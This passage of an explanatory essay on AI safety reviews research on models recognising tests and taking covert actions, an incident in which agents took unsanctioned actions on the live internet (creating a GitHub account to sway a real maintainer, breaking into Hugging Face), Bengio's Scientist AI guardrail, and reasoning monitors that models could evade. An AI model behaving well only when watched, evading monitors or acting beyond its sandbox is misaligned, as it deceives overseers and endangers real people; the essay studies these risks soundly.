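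*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, then examined how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to the task. In a varied set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed the models' written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the models treated the situation as a test and more common if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests, and that part would not carry over to real use.

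Later measurements have not removed the problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. A model that doesn't mention being tested may therefore still be able to tell. The September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

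More realistic tests would lower q, and monitoring the machine in real use would avoid the need to imitate those conditions. A machine that recognises every test may still behave just as well outside them, but testers who have only its test record can't distinguish it from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### When misunderstanding is the danger

A machine that misunderstands its instructions can still do serious harm, even if it has no tendency to ignore them. The bottle factory would have been less likely to ruin its owner if its controller had represented why he wanted bottles.

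An incident at AISI itself may be a case of this. The technical paper on it, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, covers 122 attempts at two security challenges in July 2026. AISI found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

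If the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise, it had misunderstood the process, and a better understanding of its surroundings might have prevented the attempt. Believing that it is being tested can make a machine behave well in a test of honesty, but could make it reckless in a test of hacking, because it would assume that nothing in the exercise is real. People who want machines to understand their situation therefore have a good point, even though that understanding also helps machines recognise tests. Hiding from machines whether they are being tested would protect the tests, but might leave the machines unable to tell when they are about to harm someone.

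### A system that understands without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind Guaranteed Safe AI, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have understanding but no lasting goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but could act only by answering questions.

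The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers a question using all the theories, each weighted by its probability. Training rewards the system for getting the probabilities right, not for bringing about any outcome. The system also treats human writing as evidence of what people wrote, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate that writing. This is meant to stop the system from picking up people's goals along with their knowledge.

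Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent wants to run a command on an unfamiliar server. The Scientist AI gives a 95 per cent probability to the theory that the server belongs to the exercise, in which case the command is harmless, and 5 per cent to the theory that it belongs to a real company, in which case the chance of serious harm is 60 per cent. Its answer is

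0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

If the owner sets the limit at 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the command. A system that acted on only the most likely theory would have run it. In this design the guardrail needs a good causal model, but the agent can be as opaque as the complex controller in runtime assurance.

The guardrail can only refuse commands, however, so, as with any safe stop, the agent needs a safe alternative. People also have to define serious harm, which brings back the difficulty of writing down everything an owner would object to. A system that understood people's purposes could estimate whether the owner would object, but a poor estimate would let harmful commands through.

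A more basic objection is that the Scientist AI might not remain free of goals. Anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and think its use needs to be restricted. Training could also produce a system that behaves as if it had goals, although nobody rewarded it for outcomes. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training has a single correct answer, the true probabilities, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. A system trained to seek rewards may instead use the extra power to find new ways to cheat. That is a good reason to prefer their objective, but any real system only approximates the true probabilities, and the argument doesn't establish how it behaves where the approximation is poor.

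Another objection is that companies want machines that get things done, which puts a machine that only answers questions at a commercial disadvantage. Using it as a guardrail partly answers this objection, because the company can keep its agent, but every check takes time and computing power.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with about $30 million in initial funding. The clearest evidence since then that a guardrail could work comes from more ordinary monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. OpenAI ran its current monitors on records of the July incident and estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve these monitors, so they might do less well on a new kind of attack.

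These monitors depend on the agent's reasoning being readable and honest. OpenAI's safety overview acknowledges that models like Astra could evade them under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to try. METR also had trouble using AI systems to judge other AI systems when one of its analysis agents failed to point out that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. A Scientist AI would not need the agent's reasoning to be readable and honest if it predicted the effects of a command without relying on the agent's account of it. Whether it would judge better than METR's analysis agent depends on how well it understood the network and its users.

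Even a very good guardrail protects only the systems that people connect to it. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents in July, but not the security tests in which the attack began.
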